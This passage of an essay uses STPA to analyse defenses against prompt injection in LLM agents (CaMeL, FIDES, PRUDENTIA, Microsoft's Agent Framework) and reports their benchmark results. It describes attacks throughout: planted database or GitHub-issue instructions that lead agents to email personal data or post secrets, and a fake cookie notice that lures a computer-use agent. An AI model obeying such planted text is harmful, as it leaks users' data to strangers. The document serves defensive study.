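Suppose the user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar. The planner has to learn something from the emails to know whether to act:

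1. It asks the quarantined model whether there is a request, and allows only "yes" or "no" as an answer.
2. It opens that answer, but not the emails.
3. If the answer is "yes", it has the quarantined model extract the meeting's details.
4. It passes the details to the calendar tool without opening them.

A "yes" is too short to contain an instruction, so a policy could allow the planner to act on it. In STPA's terms, FIDES turns an email that could contain any text into a signal with two values, like "brake pedal applied". A stranger could still get a false meeting into the calendar. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their AgentDojo tests, so the results below don't show how well it works.

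The three designs change the control structure in different ways:

| Design | New part of the control structure | Arrow removed |
|---|---|---|
| Doshi and colleagues | A policy engine between the agent and its tools | None, but the engine can block the agent's commands |
| CaMeL | Separate planner, reader and interpreter | From outside text to the planner |
| FIDES | A store of hidden text, a quarantined model and a policy engine | From untrusted text to the planner, until the planner opens a variable |

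In each design, the part that checks commands is ordinary software with fixed rules. An analyst can treat it as a controller whose process model consists of labels on the data. An email can affect those labels, but it can't change the rules.

### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo using GPT-4o. After they removed cases that the benchmark had misjudged, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and none against FIDES. When FIDES ran without its policy checks, 21 succeeded, because the planner could open hidden text and then act freely.

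The checks also stopped many legitimate tasks. These are the shares of tasks completed when there was no attack:

| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Hiding text recovered some of the lost tasks, except in travel, where the policies allowed many tools even in an untrusted context. GPT-4o also used the variables badly. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

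*SecureClaw* (2026) reports a rerun of CaMeL's published code on the same benchmark. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, while the paper's own system, SecureClaw, completed 59. The researchers had to adapt CaMeL's code for the comparison and had an interest in the outcome, so 29 may be a low estimate.

CaMeL hurts the performance of newer models less. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL with five models on AssetOpsBench, in which groups of agents do industrial maintenance tasks. CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

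The same study shows why a fixed set of attacks is a poor measure of CaMeL's value for a recent model. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks on unprotected models succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Fable 5 and 0% against GPT-5.5. CaMeL could hardly lower the rates for the last two. However, it limits new steps regardless of how an attack is worded, even if nobody has tried that wording yet. For an STPA analyst, who has to assume the worst case, this is a stronger reason to adopt CaMeL than a small difference in measured rates.

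### When one agent instructs another

CaMeL's protection can disappear when agents give each other work. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents that each used CaMeL. A lead agent asked a database agent for information about job applicants, then asked a notification agent to send a summary to a colleague on Slack. The researchers had put an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address.

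The instruction didn't change the first two agents' plans, because their planners never received it. But the lead agent's program pasted the summary into its request to the notification agent. That agent's planner treated the whole request as coming from its user and added a step that emailed the applicants' data to the outsider.

Peters-Gill and colleagues prevent the case described earlier, in which an order looks legitimate because it comes from an agent's proper controller. They split the message into instructions, which the second agent's planner reads, and data, which the planner can use only by name. The interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output. A control structure would show commands and data as separate arrows, and in this design the software does keep them separate. On the multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time with ordinary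 CaMeL and never with the split messages.

### Deployments

In May 2026, Microsoft included FIDES as an experimental feature in its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes an agent that sorts GitHub issues. A malicious issue contains instructions to read a file of secrets and post the contents as a comment. The agent may read the file, but the contents are labelled private and the comment tool accepts only public data, so the software blocks the comment or asks a person to approve it.

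Microsoft also worked with GitHub to add labels to GitHub's MCP server. The labels mark issues from public repositories as public and untrusted, and content from private repositories as private and trusted. An agent that has read both can't post to a public channel without approval. This rule would have stopped the attack that Invariant Labs demonstrated, in which a public issue led an agent to publish its user's salary. GitHub's command-line agent, Copilot CLI, has experimental support for these labels, but it enforces policies only for selected GitHub tools.

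The same labels might not have stopped the Cline attack, because the program pasted the title of a stranger's issue into the agent's initial prompt, which FIDES normally treats as trusted. CaMeL's planner would have read the title too. To prevent this, Cline's developers would have had to notice that a stranger could write the title and pass it separately as untrusted data. The redrawn diagram would have helped them notice, because it labels each arrow with who can write to it.

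### False data can still mislead the agent

Data can still be false when it is kept separate from commands. Costa and colleagues point out that a hostile email could still make a quarantined model return an empty summary. The user might then conclude that nothing important had arrived.

The invoice with a changed account number is a harder case. CaMeL would tag the number as coming from an untrusted document, so a policy could require the user's approval before the payment. But people normally get account numbers from invoices, so the approval request would look the same for a genuine invoice as for a forged one. To tell them apart, the user would still need the trusted list of accounts suggested earlier.

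False data can also lead an agent down the wrong branch of its own plan. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL for agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. The planner writes a program in advance, with branches for what might appear, such as a cookie notice that the agent has to close. An advertisement made to look like such a notice can get the agent to click on it and open a malicious website. The attacker doesn't need to add a step, because the plan already includes closing cookie notices. This attack works the same way as the drone decoy. Foerster and colleagues tried two defenses, comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and having a second model check the first, but found ways around both.

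These accidents can happen without an attacker. In some of Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, a lead agent asked for data about one machine or period, and another agent couldn't find it and returned data for a similar machine or period instead. The lead agent's plan was already fixed, so it carried on as if it had the right data. In STPA's terms, the lead agent had a false process model, and planning in advance had removed the step at which an ordinary agent might have noticed the mismatch. An analyst could add a constraint that the plan must include a check of the machine and period before the data is used.

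### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

Costa and colleagues classify 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as needing different actions or answers depending on what the agent finds. Li and colleagues used a narrower category, tasks that require a change of plan, and counted six. The 20 tasks make up over 40% of those in banking and Slack but 10% or less of those in travel and the office workspace. Many banking tasks involve reading a file and doing what it says, which is what the policies are meant to prevent.

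CaMeL's planner can prepare for some possibilities by writing branches into the plan, but plans soon become long. In Foerster and colleagues' study, the average plan for operating a computer contained about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 tool calls and 4 branches for AgentDojo. About half of a typical plan never ran. Their system kept at most 57% of the performance that leading models achieved without this protection.

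"Do what Anna asks in her last message" is harder to handle, because Anna could ask for anything. CaMeL's planner would have to predict her request before reading it. FIDES could open the message, but the agent would then need approval for each action with serious consequences. In tasks like this, the user deliberately lets the email carry a command, so the agent can't do the task if the design removes the command arrow.

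### Labels can be wrong

A policy engine that receives a wrong label has a wrong process model, and an analyst can look for the causes as with any other wrong process model. Some causes are simple omissions. In Microsoft's release, a tool without a label counts as trusted and public, so forgetting to label the inbox would turn off the protection for email. Microsoft is considering the opposite default, so that forgetting a label would be inconvenient but not dangerous.

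Other labels are guesses. Costa and colleagues infer who may read an email from its sender and recipients, but someone may have shared it more widely. GitHub's server labels everything in a private repository as trusted, but a developer may have pasted a stranger's text into it. A single label can also cover too much, such as both Anna's request and the stranger's paragraph pasted under it.

Labels can also be out of date. A list of permitted readers made in March would still have let the former project lead receive the merger papers in June.

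Finally, the software may fail to track an influence. Suppose a plan sends a report to Anna if an email mentions an invoice, and to Ben otherwise. Both names are trusted because the user supplied them, but the email's content determines which one the program uses. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that CaMeL's interpreter, and their own version of it, can miss some dependencies of this kind, a problem identified in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026). FIDES deliberately doesn't track secrets that leak through an agent's choice of actions, because Costa and colleagues judged that stopping such leaks would block too much useful work.

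### People get tired of confirming

All these designs rely on a person to decide cases the rules can't settle. People who see many approval requests may start approving them without reading. Willison quotes CaMeL's developers, who acknowledge this problem, and adds that even careful people make mistakes when tired. In STPA's terms, the user becomes a controller whose approval can be unsafe. The user also needs feedback that explains the risk, for example by showing who wrote the text behind a request and who would receive the data. Microsoft's developers admit that the approval requests in their Agent Framework don't yet explain the risk well.

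*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier comparisons were unfair to designs like FIDES. Many real agents ask for approval before any serious action, but benchmarks count their tasks as completed without counting those approvals. Kolluri and colleagues therefore count the approvals an agent needs. On AgentDojo, simple label checks reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of tasks completed.

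PRUDENTIA builds on FIDES and gives its planner information about the labels and policies so that the planner can avoid unnecessary approval requests. It needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than existing designs. PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to endorse a document instead of approving each action. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once and the agent can do all ten.

Endorsement saves effort, but it turns the whole email into trusted text. If a stranger has slipped an eleventh job into the list, the agent may do that too. Separate approvals would give the user a chance to notice it, although by then the user might be approving everything. Reading the email carefully once may be safer than carelessly approving eleven requests, but Kolluri and colleagues didn't test whether people who see fewer requests are better at refusing a harmful one. They counted approvals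 in tasks without attacks and assumed that a person would grant every one.
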